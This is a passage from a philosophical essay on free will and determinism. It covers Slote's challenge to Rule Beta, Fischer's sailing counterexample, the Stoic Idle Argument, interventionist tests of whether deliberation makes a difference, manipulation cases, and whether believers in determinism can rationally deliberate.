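Slote (1982), in *Selective necessity and the free will problem*, questioned Beta without first defining ability, fourteen years before McKay and Johnson published their coin-toss counterexample. He proposed that the same rule fails for several familiar kinds of necessity, for a reason that also applies to "no choice".

One of Slote's examples is obligation. I have promised Jones that I will go to the party, and I have promised Smith that if I go, I will bring champagne. So I have an obligation to go, and an obligation to bring champagne if I go. But Slote denies that I have an obligation to bring champagne, because I never promised anyone that, and there is nobody I would owe it to. This is easier to accept if we distinguish what I am obliged to do from what I ought to do. Perhaps I ought to bring champagne, since I can't otherwise keep both promises.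 But an obligation of this kind comes from a promise to a particular person and covers only what was promised.

His other main example concerns accidents. Jules is at the bank because his boss sent him, so it is no accident that he is there. It is also no accident that if he is at the bank, he is alive, because that is a necessary truth. But five minutes earlier he swerved by chance and so avoided being killed by a truck. It is therefore an accident that he is alive. This is possible because a plan need not include everything it depends on, and the boss's plan included Jules being at the bank but not his being alive.

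Slote calls such necessities *selective*, meaning that they can arise only in certain restricted ways. A necessity can be relative to something without being selective. If "it ought to be that p" means that p follows from an ideal moral code, then "ought" is relative to the code, but whatever follows from things that ought to be also ought to be, since it too follows from the code. Necessities that come from promises and plans are selective because a promise or plan covers particular things but not their consequences.

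He then proposes that "no choice" is selective in the same way. When we say that we can now do nothing about a past event, he thinks, we mean that our present desires, beliefs, abilities and character are no part of its explanation. Something is unavoidable for people at a time if what brings it about does so without making use of the desires and so on that they have around that time. To apply this to Mara, it helps to bring in the laws before the past, which makes no difference to the logic:

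1. *If L, then (if P, then Mara calls).* Determinism makes this a necessary truth, and Mara's desires do not help to explain necessary truths. It is unavoidable for her.
2. *L.* Whatever makes the laws what they are, such as deeper laws or the basic structure of the universe, has nothing to do with her wish to get well. This is unavoidable too.
3. *If P, then Mara calls.* This follows from the laws, and Slote holds that it has the same sort of necessity as they have.
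4. *P.* The world was in that state a thousand years before her birth, and nothing she now wants or believes had any part in it. Unavoidable again.
5. *Mara calls.* She calls because her temperature has risen, because she believes that the practice closes at six, and because she cares more about her health than about making a fuss. What brings about the call makes use of all this, so the call is *not* unavoidable.

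Beta would have us infer from lines 3 and 4 that the call is unavoidable. On Slote's account, both lines are unavoidable but the call is not, so the rule is invalid. The past and the laws bring the call about through Mara's own motives, and on his account an outcome that comes about in that way is not unavoidable for her.

The proposal is attractive because it considers how Mara's call actually came about, not what would have happened if she had chosen differently. It is also fairly close to Hausmann's 2018 suggestion to understand "no choice" by asking what a person's acts explain. But it raises an awkward question, which Holton puts briefly in the lecture notes *Free Will III*: where does the unavoidability stop? Mara's worry at five o'clock comes from her fever and her upbringing. Nothing she wants at five seems to have produced it, so on Slote's account the worry is presumably unavoidable.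 We then have to say that every desire and belief that led to the call was unavoidable for her, while the call was not. Slote may be willing to say this, but an incompatibilist will not be reassured.

Holton also questions whether obligation is a good model. Obligation concerns what we must do to act rightly, whereas N in the Consequence Argument concerns what is possible, so a rule might fail for obligation and hold for possibility. Van Inwagen, who thought Slote's paper important, defended his argument in *Modal Inference and the Free-Will Problem* against the charge that it rests on invalid modal reasoning.

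### A boat that can only sail west

The most detailed criticism is in Fischer's *Power Necessity* (1986). Fischer objects only to the claim that what explains Slote's examples also explains a failure of Beta for "no choice". He does not dispute the examples themselves.

Slote writes of "the" explanation of an event, but an event may have several. Mara's call has an explanation that mentions her worry about the fever. Under determinism, Fischer says, it must also have an explanation that mentions only the state of the world before she was born and the laws, since these entail the call. So Slote's account can mean two things:

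- **The lenient reading:** something is unavoidable for Mara if *at least one* explanation of it leaves out her present motives.
- **The strict reading:** something is unavoidable for Mara only if *every* explanation of it leaves them out.

On the lenient reading, the remote past is unavoidable. It is plausible that Mara's particular worries don't help to explain a general law, but they might help to explain "If P, then Mara calls," which is about her. Fischer grants that whatever explains a general law also explains its instances, so this conditional is unavoidable as well. But the explanation of the call from the remote past and the laws leaves out her motives, so the call is unavoidable too and Beta has not failed.

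On the strict reading, Mara's call is avoidable, as Slote wants, because one explanation of it includes her motives. It is less clear that "If P, then Mara calls" is unavoidable. If her motives help explain the call, they may also help explain the conditional. Slote could answer that we can explain an instance of a law only by citing the law. Fischer leaves the point open because he thinks the strict reading is wrong for another reason.

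He imagines that he is out sailing and can only sail west because of the wind and the condition of his boat. He wrongly thinks he could go east if he wanted to, but he decides to go west, and does. On the strict reading, his sailing west was avoidable, because an explanation of his course includes his wish to go west. But his course was unavoidable, since he would have gone west whatever he had wanted. Worse, the strict reading seems to imply that no action is ever unavoidable. If something I do has no explanation in terms of my motives or reasoning, it is hard to see how it could be an action of mine rather than something that happens to me.

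So Slote needs the lenient reading to give "unavoidable" its proper meaning and the strict reading for the call to count as avoidable, and Fischer suspects that Slote switched between them without noticing.

I think Fischer is not quite fair to Slote about the lenient reading. Slote's definition depends on whether what brings about the call makes use of Mara's motives, not on whether an explanation mentions them. An account of the call that starts a thousand years before her birth and skips straight to the phone leaves out her worry, but the past still brings about her call by bringing about her worry, just as the first domino knocks over the last by knocking over the ones between. On this reading, determinism provides no way of bringing about the call that bypasses Mara's motives, so the call is still avoidable.

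Even on this more generous reading, Slote's account still fails in the case of the boat. The sailor's wish took him west, and nothing that bypassed his wish did. The wind and the state of the boat ruled out every other course, but this had no effect on the day because he never tried another. His sailing west was still unavoidable. Slote's account depends only on what actually produced an act, but something can make an act unavoidable without helping to produce it.

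Slote suggested another reading to Fischer in correspondence, on which something is unavoidable if the *best* explanation of it leaves out the agent's present motives. This would seem to give Slote what he needs, because the best explanation of Mara's call includes her fever and her worry, not the state of the universe in the remote past. Fischer objects that Slote does not say what makes one explanation better than another, which the proposal depends on. He also objects that the sailor could not have avoided going west, even though the best explanation of his course is surely that he wanted to go west.

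### Whether "no choice" is partly about knowledge

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Elbow Room* (1984), praised Slote's paper as pioneering but thought Slote had overlooked that his selective necessity might really be a kind of knowledge. By 1985 Slote partly agreed. He wrote that the inability to do otherwise may involve enough knowledge to make the rule fail, though it is not simply a matter of what we know.

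This would matter because knowledge seems to break the rule too. Holton illustrates it with Robert Nozick's theory, on which you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Someone in Cambridge, Massachusetts, can know that she is there, because if she weren't, she would be in Boston or Somerville and would notice. She can also know that if she is in Cambridge, she is not just a brain kept in a Martian vat and fed illusions of Massachusetts. But she can't know that she is not such a brain, because if she were, the illusion would be perfect and she would still believe she wasn't one.

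Fischer thinks examples like this are too controversial to help. If we are sure someone doesn't know that the animal in front of him is not a cleverly disguised mule, we may well start to doubt whether he knows it is a zebra. But he accepts that the rule can fail for knowledge in a more ordinary way. Mara may know that the practice closes at six, and know that if it closes at six, she has to call before then, but be too feverish to put the two together. She then doesn't believe that she has to call before six, so she doesn't know it.

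That failure arises because knowing something requires believing it, and people don't always draw the conclusions they are entitled to. Fischer finds nothing similar in unavoidability. The sailor's course would have been unavoidable even if nobody had ever worked out why. Unavoidability depends on whether an explanation of the right kind exists, not on whether anyone has given or accepted it. This makes it look more like "ought", which covers whatever follows from the code, than like a promise, which someone has to make. If so, we should not expect it to be selective.

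### What Slote would have to add

Slote's examples, if we accept them, show that Beta does not hold for everything we call necessity, so nobody can defend the rule just by pointing out that it holds for logical necessity. Fischer agrees, and is not certain that the rule is valid for "no choice". But he objects that if the Consequence Argument does fail at this step, we do not yet have an explanation of why. Slote saw an obvious need for technical work on the logic of selective necessities.

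A better account would have to make the sailor's course unavoidable and Mara's call avoidable. It would also have to deal with a case that Fischer credits to Christopher Hill. Jones kills someone in a blind rage, and we may want to excuse him on the ground that he couldn't help it. But his rage is one of his present motives, and it is what makes the killing unavoidable. So coming from the agent's motives is not enough to make an act avoidable. The motives must also leave the agent able to reason, as Mara's fever and worry left her.

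To handle the boat case, the natural addition is that an act is also unavoidable if it would have happened whatever the agent had wanted. The sailor would have gone west whatever he had wanted, whereas Mara would have left the phone in her bag if she had cared a little more about not making a fuss. I think this gives the right answer in both cases. But it brings back a conditional account of what people can do, which Slote's proposal had seemed able to avoid. Fischer suspected from the start that the proposal was plausible only if some such account was true. The addition also brings back the problem of Lehrer's candy, since the man would have taken a red one if he had wanted to.

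An incompatibilist may also insist that the past and the laws are to Mara what the wind is to the sailor. The obvious reply is that the wind would have been the same whatever the sailor wanted, while the past and the laws could not both have been the same if Mara had wanted something else enough to act on it. But anyone who gives this reply concedes that NP and NL are not both true in the repaired sense, and so has not denied the step while keeping the premises in their strongest form.

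## Checking the step from a settled action to idle deliberation

Suppose the Consequence Argument succeeds, so that both premises are true and the rule is valid. Then if Mara's world is deterministic, neither she nor anyone else ever had a choice about whether she called her doctor. This alone doesn't show that her worrying over the thermometer had no effect, though many people would draw that conclusion. That conclusion is about causes, and the Consequence Argument has no premise about causes. Its operator N concerns what people have a choice about, and determinism as defined is a thesis about what entails what. Showing that her deliberation was idle takes a further argument, and the oldest one is about a sick person and a doctor.

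### Whether or not you call

Cicero set out the Idle Argument in *On Fate*, which The Logic Museum prints in Latin and English:

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers called it the Idle Argument because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero adds that the argument does not need the word "fate". It can start instead from the claim that it has been true from all eternity that you will recover from your illness, and the rest of the argument stays the same. The Christian writer Origen was still discussing it nearly three centuries after Cicero.

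Critics used the argument against the Stoics, who held that everything happens by fate. Chrysippus, who led the school in the third century BC, replied that some facts are simple and come about whatever you do, while others are complex and depend on other fated events, which scholars now call "co-fated". If it is fated that Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it would be silly to infer that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. If it is fated that Laius will have a son, it is also fated that he will sleep with a woman. Likewise, it may be just as much fated that you call the doctor as that you get well. Cicero's example of a simple fact is the death of Socrates on a particular day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* calls this example inapt, because the day depended on what Socrates did. A better example is that he would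 die at some time or other.

Wrestling requires an opponent, but many people recover from illness without a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, therefore takes Chrysippus to mean that an outcome is co-fated with whatever it needed in the actual case, even if other people reach the same outcome without it. On this interpretation, the Idle Argument mistakenly treats fate as a series of milestones in a person's life, whereas the Stoics meant the whole network of causes and effects, including what people think and do. This view is close to determinism, except that the Stoics thought a wise god had arranged the network.

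The mistake is in the words "whether or not", which can be read in two ways. If the two conditionals in line 1 are material conditionals, like the one in Rule Beta, then "if you call, you will recover" and "if you do not call, you will recover" are both true whenever you will in fact recover. But they are also true of a patient whose life the doctor saves, so they give nobody a reason not to call. Read as counterfactuals, they mean that you would recover if you called and would also recover if you did not. Calling is then useless, but the counterfactuals do not follow from the fact that you will recover, even if the past and the laws settle that you will. The argument seems to work because line 1 is trivially true on the first reading, while line 4 needs the second. Tim O'Keefe gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*. Even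 if earlier causes determine that he will recover from cancer, it can still be true that he would die if he did not seek treatment.

The sceptic Carneades, who came after Chrysippus, also rejected the Idle Argument. According to Cicero, he argued instead that if everything happens through earlier causes, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens through earlier causes. This argument is recognisably an ancestor of the Consequence Argument. Its conclusion is about power, so someone who accepts it can still think that doctors cure people.

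Around 200 AD the Aristotelian philosopher Alexander of Aphrodisias applied the Idle Argument to deliberation itself. If the Stoics are right, he argued, then even after deliberating we must do "what we would have done if we had not deliberated". His argument has the same gap as the original. Determinism implies that Mara calls after thinking it over, but not that she would have called without thinking. O'Keefe imagines accepting a job after careful thought. It is no more true that he would have accepted it without thinking than that he would have recovered from an illness without treatment.

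Tad Brennan objects that Chrysippus still has not shown that deliberating has a point, because we can't make sense of deliberation unless the deliberator has at least two options. Hildebrandt answers for Chrysippus that both options are open from the deliberator's point of view, since only her own nature prevents her from taking one of them. Brennan's objection concerns the options a person must have in order to deliberate, and does not show that her deliberation has no effects.

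Huemer's reading of N can again make the Consequence Argument sound like fatalism, because on that reading, if the argument succeeds, Mara calls no matter what anyone does. But his phrase covers only the acts that people are able to perform. If determinism is true and the Consequence Argument is sound, the only acts people are able to perform are the ones they do perform, and Mara calls if everyone does what they in fact do. Making up her mind without any thought is not one of those acts. So we can accept that she calls no matter what anyone does, in Huemer's sense, and still think that she would not have called if she had not thought about it.

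### A hundred patients

We can test whether something affects a result by varying it, keeping the other relevant circumstances the same, and seeing whether the result changes. Suppose a hundred patients in a deterministic world all recover. Forty are mildly ill and would recover without a doctor. The other sixty are severely ill and recover only if they call a doctor, which they do only because they deliberate. If we remove the deliberation but leave the illnesses, telephones and doctors as they were, the sixty do not call, and only forty patients recover. The past and the laws settled all hundred recoveries, but sixty of them depended on deliberation.

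If Mara were one of the hundred, she could not tell which group she was in just from knowing that her recovery was settled. The Idle Argument is right that calling would make no difference to the forty, but this is because they are only mildly ill, and it would be equally true in a world full of chance. The second line of the argument is no better than the first. Suppose one more patient is as ill as the sixty, finds the Idle Argument convincing and stays in bed. He does not recover, and although the past and the laws settled that too, he would have recovered if he had called.

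The test must change the patients' deliberation in a way that affects the call only through that deliberation. If we stopped them deliberating with a strong sedative, they would fail to call because they were asleep, and we would mistake an effect of being awake for an effect of deliberating. Philosophers call a change that meets this condition an intervention, and "interventionism" is the view that one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, credit this view to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward.

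Now suppose that the sixty have a device in their brains that makes them call at half past five whatever they think. As before, the past and the laws settle that all hundred patients recover, but now all hundred would still recover without the deliberation. The patients in the two worlds may even have the same thoughts in the same order. Determinism holds in both worlds, but deliberation makes a difference in only one, so determinism cannot explain why it is idle in the other.

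The device makes deliberation idle by bypassing it, that is, by producing the action without going through the patients' beliefs, desires and reasoning. Slote made a similar idea central to his account of what is unavoidable. Bypassing does not require determinism. Suppose the device works by chance, nine times out of ten, and nothing else can make the sixty call. On average, 54 of them call and 94 patients recover, whether or not anyone deliberates. Nothing settles who will recover, but deliberation is still idle.

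One Stoic image does seem to make fate such a device. A dog tied to a cart can trot along willingly or be dragged, but it goes where the cart goes either way. O'Keefe thinks that Chrysippus, at least, probably meant that resisting fate is impossible, since even our attempts to resist are part of it. O'Keefe rejects the reading that our decisions affect only how a fixed outcome arrives, because that would make deliberation futile, which Chrysippus denied.

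The test can miss a cause when there is a backup, like the hidden watcher who would have stepped in if Mara had started to decide against calling. If the device is only on standby, the patients' own thinking produces the calls but makes no difference to whether they happen. So although a changed result is good evidence that deliberation was a cause, an unchanged result does not prove that it caused nothing.

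If epiphenomenalism is true, the patients' conscious thinking does nothing even when no device is present. On this view, thoughts are by-products of brain processes and have no effects of their own, as the noise of an engine does not turn the wheels. We could remove the conscious thoughts of the sixty, leave their brain processes as they were, and still get sixty calls. Deliberation, as they experience it, would be idle. This threat does not depend on determinism. Vihvelin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions worlds in which minds are not physical but obey deterministic laws, and nothing prevents such minds from moving bodies.

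### Changing the deliberation without changing the world

A determinist might object that the test requires something impossible. Given the actual past and laws, the sixty were bound to deliberate, so to imagine them not deliberating, we have to imagine either a small miracle or a different past. The determinist might then ask why what happens in such a world should tell us anything about this one.

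To ask what would have happened without the deliberation, we do have to imagine a miracle or a different past. But if we keep the exact past and the exact laws, we cannot vary the deliberation at all, and a test that we cannot carry out does not show that deliberation is idle. The same difficulty arises for every other cause in a deterministic world. If a patient took antibiotics, the past and the laws entailed that he took them, so to ask what would have happened without them is also to imagine a miracle or a different past. Anyone who rejects the test for this reason has to reject it for antibiotics, viruses and doctors as well, and deliberation would then be no more idle than they are.

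The result does not depend on which departure we choose. On Lewis's view, if a patient had not deliberated, a few neurons would have misfired shortly beforehand, and she might have watched television instead. On Dorr's view, the laws would have held and some particles would have been in very slightly different places all along. Either way, she is just as ill, the practice still closes at six, and nobody calls it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* reports Alexander Reutlinger's argument that interventionists could drop their special notion of an intervention and use one of Lewis's miracles to set a variable to a new value. Whether or not he is right about causation in general, a miracle of this kind is enough to work out what would have happened if the hundred patients had not deliberated.

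Incompatibilists have no special reason to reject the test. They disagreed with Lewis and Dorr about whether Mara was *able* to do something that would have required a miracle or a different past, and the test does not attribute any such ability to her. We can know that the tides would be higher if the moon were much closer to the earth, although nobody is able to move the moon. Similarly, van Inwagen can say that none of the sixty was able to avoid deliberating, and also that if they had not deliberated they would not have recovered.

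### "In the hands of the subject"

Pećnjak and Anić (2026), in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, give a much better argument against deliberation than the Idle Argument. They are not fatalists, since they agree that the outcome could have been different if the initial state of the world or the laws had been different. Nor do they rely on van Inwagen's claim that people who believe in determinism cannot consistently deliberate. They ask whether there is any deliberation in a deterministic world in the first place, and they argue as follows:

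1. If determinism is true, the initial states of the world and the laws causally determine every later state, mental as well as physical.
2. Deliberation is an extended process of weighing incompatible options and eventually choosing one, through the agent's own extra effort.
3. Deliberation is active. It is something we undertake, not something that happens to us.
4. In a deterministic world, nobody can initiate and control their own mental processes.
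5. So if determinism is true, there is no deliberation.

On this view, Mara did not really undertake to think about the call. She slipped into an unavoidable chain of thoughts, and no step of it could have been different. Pećnjak and Anić borrow a metaphor from the philosopher David Velleman and say that such a person is only an arena in which the process occurs. It seems to her that she is making up her mind, but the initial states and the laws produced that impression too. They fully explain her thinking and its result, so any independent control on her part is redundant. Because only one outcome was possible, she did not really weigh two. Pećnjak and Anić say the same of Neil Levy's case of a woman choosing between two doors.

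This is the most serious case for idleness, because it starts from something that determinism does imply. But it concludes that deliberation does not exist, not that it has no effect. Even if we use "deliberation" as Pećnjak and Anić do, the sixty patients still compared symptoms, remembered past illnesses and reached a decision, and they would not have recovered otherwise. We would need another word for this process, but it would not be idle in the sense of making no difference.

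Their claim about redundancy is a greater threat. Something is redundant if we could remove it and lose nothing. If two doctors each give a patient a full course of the same antibiotic, one course is redundant. Mara's thinking and the remote past are not like the two courses. Given the laws, the state of the world a thousand years before her birth is enough for the call, but it is also enough for the thinking, and it leads to the call through the thinking. We cannot remove the thinking and keep both that past and those laws, so we cannot say that they would have produced the call without it.

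Earlier causes work through later ones. When Mara speaks into her phone, a mast picks up the signal and passes it on, and the receptionist hears her. Her speaking explains what the receptionist hears, but that doesn't make the mast redundant. If a complete explanation in terms of earlier states made everything later redundant, every middle link in every chain of causes would be idle. The virus would not have caused Mara's fever, because earlier states explain both. Only the first state of the world would have caused anything, and if there was no first state, which determinism allows, nothing would have. Pećnjak and Anić cannot accept this result, since their first premise is that states of the world cause later ones.

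They could answer that they call only *independent* control redundant. That is fair, and a compatibilist can accept it, because Mara's reasoning is not an extra force added to the causes that produced it. But even if she needs no independent control to make the call, she may still need to reason to make it.

Weighing also doesn't require more than one possible outcome. A balance holding two bags of flour can tip only one way, given their weights, but it still compares them, and it would have tipped the other way if the other bag had been heavier. Mara's comparison of her reasons is similarly sensitive, since she would have stayed off the phone if her temperature had fallen. An incompatibilist will object that a balance doesn't choose anything, but this is the complaint that Mara has no choice, which we have already granted for the sake of argument.

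The step to line 4 depends on what it takes to control one's own mental processes. In one familiar sense, people in a deterministic world can control them. A tune stuck in Mara's head carries on whether she wants it to or not. But when she considers whether to call, she looks for the relevant facts, rechecks the thermometer because she isn't sure she read it properly, and stops when she has an answer. These two processes differ under determinism, even though the past and the laws settle both.

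Pećnjak and Anić use a more demanding sense. They say that nothing is in the hands of the subject if we understand a subject as "capable to introduce a causal chain". They presumably mean a chain that does not continue an earlier one, because Mara plainly starts a series of events when she dials. Determinism rules out subjects like that. The same standard explains why they hold that determinists who live in a libertarian world can deliberate, despite their false belief about that world. Pećnjak and Anić care about where a process begins, not what the person believes or whether the process has effects. So their argument shows at most that deliberation in a deterministic world is not an ultimate source, which nobody should dispute.

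### The demand for an ultimate source

Some philosophers think this is what is wrong with determinism. Robert Kane describes free will as the power to be "the ultimate creators or originators" of our own purposes. He requires only that some of our choices begin with us, the "self-forming" ones that help make us who we are. Source incompatibilism is the view that determinism takes away free will because it prevents us from being the ultimate sources of what we do. According to Vihvelin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who argue this way may concede that deliberation and choice have effects, but they object to where those effects come from.

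Chrysippus answered a similar argument. If you push a cylinder on a slope, your push starts it moving, but it keeps rolling because of its shape. He thought that what we see and hear is like the push, while what we do about it depends on our character. But Mara's character also has causes, and she did not choose them. Hildebrandt replies that most people would not accept the excuse that eating the cake was not up to me because my parents taught me to love chocolate. This is a reasonable account of how we treat excuses, but it will not settle the matter, because a source incompatibilist thinks our ordinary practice is mistaken if determinism is true.

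It is hard to say what would make Mara the ultimate source of her decision. If the decision has no sufficient cause, it might begin a causal chain, but it is unclear how that puts it under her control. Kane suggests that a person's reasons cause such decisions without guaranteeing them. This makes the decision less like a random event, but the reasons have causes of their own, so the chain still leads back beyond her. Chisholm and others hold that the person, rather than any event in the person, causes the choice, but many philosophers doubt that this is coherent. If nobody could be an ultimate source in any kind of world, then determinism is not what prevents us from being one.

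Source incompatibilists have also tried to illustrate the demand with stories about manipulation. Derk Pereboom imagines a series of cases about a man called Plum. In the first, neuroscientists directly manipulate Plum's reasoning so that he decides as they intend. In later cases the control moves further into his past, and the last case involves only ordinary determinism. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no later case differs from it in a relevant way. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he reports Fischer's answer that Plum is not responsible when the manipulation is direct, because the mechanism that produces his act is not his own, but can be responsible if someone merely designed him at the start of his life. Neither philosopher needs to say that Plum's deliberation is idle, because the manipulators get what they want by controlling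 how he deliberates.

Interventionism has given compatibilists a new way to answer these stories. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argued in 2017 that the actions of manipulated people have a different *causal source* from the actions of people who are merely determined. They used two cases adapted from Alfred Mele. Danny, who lives in a deterministic world, finds a wallet with $500 in it, thinks for a while and keeps the money. Manny's life is the same, except that thirty years earlier a goddess called Diana assembled the cell he grew from so that he would keep the money. Many people think Manny did not act freely. If they are right, and nothing relevant distinguishes him from Danny, then Danny did not act freely either, and neither does anyone else in a deterministic world.

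For Deery and Nahmias, the causal source of an event is the cause with the strongest invariant relation to it. One cause is stronger than another in this respect if it meets two conditions, to which Tierney and Glick give names:

- **Reliability:** with the background circumstances fixed, changes in the cause predict the effect over a wider range of changes.
- **Stability:** the relation between cause and effect continues to hold under a wider range of background circumstances.

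Danny's decision would still have led him to keep the money if it had been raining or the wallet had been a different colour. An event in the remote past that helped produce his decision has no such stable relation to the theft, because small changes elsewhere would have led to a different result. So Danny's own decision is the causal source of the theft. But Diana meant Manny to take the money and could ensure that he did, and she would have adjusted her plan for rain or a policeman. Her decision, not Manny's, is therefore the causal source of his theft.

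If this is right, determinism does not make the remote past a better source of Mara's call than her own deliberation. Her deliberation has earlier causes, so it is not an *ultimate* source, but it may be the source in the sense that matters to freedom.

Tierney and Glick object that the two conditions can conflict. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin's decision is more reliably related to the murder, because it can vary in many more ways, such as the method, the day and the hour. The boss's decision is more stably related to it, because the assassin would go ahead even if she had a cold or the weather was bad, and if she failed, the boss could hire someone else. It is therefore unclear which of them is the causal source.

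If the source has to be best in both respects, neither of them is the source and neither is responsible for the murder. If being best in one respect is enough, both are responsible, which seems correct. But Manny's decision is as reliably related to his theft as Diana's is, so he is also a causal source, and the contrast with Danny disappears. If only stability counts, a pothole could be the source of a car crash, and the inattentive driver would not be responsible. If being a source comes in degrees, Manny is a source to the same degree as Danny, although Diana is a source to a higher degree than Manny.

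These objections seem to me to weaken the attempt to distinguish Manny from Danny, though a compatibilist can instead accept that both act freely. Vihvelin asks in her entry why, if there is no relevant difference between them, we should conclude that Danny is unfree because Manny is, rather than that Manny is free because Danny is. In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias object to the story itself. They argue that in worlds with laws like ours, determinism does not make possible the perfect prediction Diana would need to be sure of getting what she wants.

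Both sides agree that Danny's and Manny's decisions caused them to keep the money. If either man had decided to return the wallet, he would probably have returned it. So even if Tierney and Glick are right and the source incompatibilists are too, deliberation in a deterministic world can still cause what people do and make a difference to it.

Alexander had another argument that avoids the question of whether deliberation is idle. Hildebrandt thinks it is Alexander's best objection to the Stoics. Suppose we can't tell whether determinism is true. If we wrongly reject it, Alexander says, we go wrong only in words, because we do what we were always going to do. If we wrongly accept it, we may grow lazy and fail to do things we could have done. It is therefore safer not to believe it. Hildebrandt doubts that many people would become lazy because they thought their actions made no difference,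 but suggests that some might lose the motivation to make an effort if they thought they were not the ultimate source of what they did.

The first half of Alexander's reasoning repeats the mistake of treating something as having no effect because it was settled in advance. Even if the past and the laws settled that people would hold a false belief about determinism, that belief could still lead them to act worse than they would have without it, for example by punishing someone more harshly.

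## Deliberating while believing the outcome is determined

Suppose Mara believes in determinism. As she looks at the thermometer, she thinks the state of the world a thousand years ago, together with the laws of nature, already entails either that she will call her doctor or that she won't. Her deliberation can have its usual effects, whatever she believes about them. But some philosophers think anyone who believes the outcome is already determined while making up her mind is contradicting herself.

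The opposing view, deliberation-compatibilism, says that people can rationally deliberate while believing that factors beyond their control causally determine what they will do. It does not require compatibilism about free will, and Caruso (2020) defends it in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* although he thinks that determinism rules out free will. As evidence, he says that he thought about what to wear that morning, considering the weather and whom he might see, while believing in determinism. His opponents can accept this and still question whether he was being consistent.

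### Two doors

In *An Essay on Free Will*, van Inwagen holds that people who deliberate about whether to do A or B show by their behaviour that they believe both acts are possible for them. He asks us to imagine a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked and the other unlocked, without knowing which. The man can wonder which handle to try first, but it seems that he can't deliberate about which door to leave by, because he can't make up his mind to leave by the left-hand door while he thinks it may well be locked. According to *Sceptical Deliberations* (Chevarie-Cossette 2020), almost everyone in the debate accepts this verdict about cases with the same structure.

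Van Inwagen's explanation is that the man lacks the belief that he can leave by either door. If deliberation always requires such a belief, determinists are in trouble:

1. Anyone who deliberates between A and B believes that each is possible for her.
2. A determinist believes that only one of them is possible for her.
3. So a determinist who deliberates has contradictory beliefs.

Determinists still deliberate every day, and van Inwagen thought that anyone who rejects free will is therefore condemned to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency". In his later book, he suggests that such people may think free will an illusion in the abstract but believe in their own free will in everyday life. He does not offer this as proof that we are free. If we could not survive without believing in our own free will, evolution would have given us the belief whether or not it was true.

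Line 2 does not follow from a belief in determinism alone. As Chevarie-Cossette points out, a determinist who is also a compatibilist thinks that she can do either A or B, and this belief can be rational even if compatibilism is false. The argument is therefore a problem only for people who believe they lack alternatives. Suppose, then, that Mara also accepts the Consequence Argument. She now believes that only one of her two options is possible for her, though she doesn't know which.

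Line 1 is too strong, but weakening it does not help Mara. In another of Chevarie-Cossette's examples, James is deciding whether to walk to work along Oxford Street or Divinity Street. He has no belief about whether either is open today. He assumes that both are, which is reasonable because he has no evidence that either is blocked. So a rational deliberator need not believe that all her options are available. Chevarie-Cossette proposes instead that she must not believe that one of them is unavailable. James meets this requirement, but Mara does not.

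### Open as far as the agent can tell

Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, agrees that deliberators presume their options to be open, but he disputes what "open" means. On van Inwagen's reading, Mara presumes that nothing in the past or present, together with the laws, entails that she will call or that she won't. That presumption contradicts determinism. On Kapitan's reading, she presumes only that neither outcome follows from anything she believes. He imagines a hiker at a fork in the path whose companion asks whether he is aware of anything that will cause him to choose one way or the other. The hiker says he isn't, and that as far as he can tell the choice is entirely up to him.

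Kapitan makes openness relative to what people *take themselves* to believe at the time, rather than to what they know or actually believe. He may believe that he won't fly to Copenhagen tomorrow without knowing it, since an emergency could call him there, and this belief is enough to keep him from deliberating about the flight. But people also lose track of their beliefs. Mr Hawkins decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three. By the afternoon he has forgotten, and he wonders whether to play golf at three. He is deliberating about golf even though his own belief about the bowling rules it out.

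On this account, Mara presumes that calling is open to her if she presumes two things: that she would call if and only if she chose to, and that neither her calling nor her not calling follows from any set of her beliefs.

A determinist can presume both without contradiction. Mara believes that whatever she does is determined, but she does not believe that calling in particular is determined, or that not calling is. It does not follow, as her opponents might claim, that she must believe her call is undetermined. "She does not believe it is determined" can mean that she rejects the idea or that she has no opinion, and a deliberator needs only to have no opinion. Kapitan thinks that confusing these two meanings is part of what makes van Inwagen's reading attractive.

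Kapitan tests his account with the case of Nadia, who is choosing a flavour in an ice cream shop. She knows that chocolate gives her a rash, and believes that her fear of the rash will cause her not to choose it. She would eat chocolate if she chose it, but she doesn't consider it, because her beliefs already rule it out. That leaves 32 flavours. An astrologer has told her that it is already determined that she will not choose a certain one of these. He didn't say which one, and she believes him. If deliberators had to believe that every option was undetermined, Nadia could not rationally deliberate and would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, because she is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get a flavour only by choosing it.

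Nadia's case is easier than Mara's. Nadia thinks only one of 32 options is ruled out, whereas a determinist who accepts the Consequence Argument thinks all but one are. Kapitan holds that the answer is the same if Nadia is a thorough determinist, though he concedes that intuitions conflict here.

Unlike Nadia, the man with two doors fails the requirement about choosing, because he believes that there is a door he would not get through even if he chose it. Nadia doesn't believe that the shop would refuse her any flavour she chose. The astrologer has told her only that she won't choose a certain one.

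### Pereboom's two conditions

Pereboom has refined this reply into two conditions on rational deliberation, which Caruso adopts:

- **Uncertainty.** To deliberate rationally among several distinct acts, a person must not be certain, of any of them, that she will do it or that she will not. Also, for each act, the proposition that she will do it must be consistent with every proposition that is "settled" for her in that context. If it is inconsistent with one of them, she must not believe that it is.
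- **Efficacy.** To deliberate rationally about whether to do one act or another, she must believe that if, as a result of deliberating, she judged one of them to be best, then under normal conditions she would do it on the basis of that deliberation. She must believe the same about the other.

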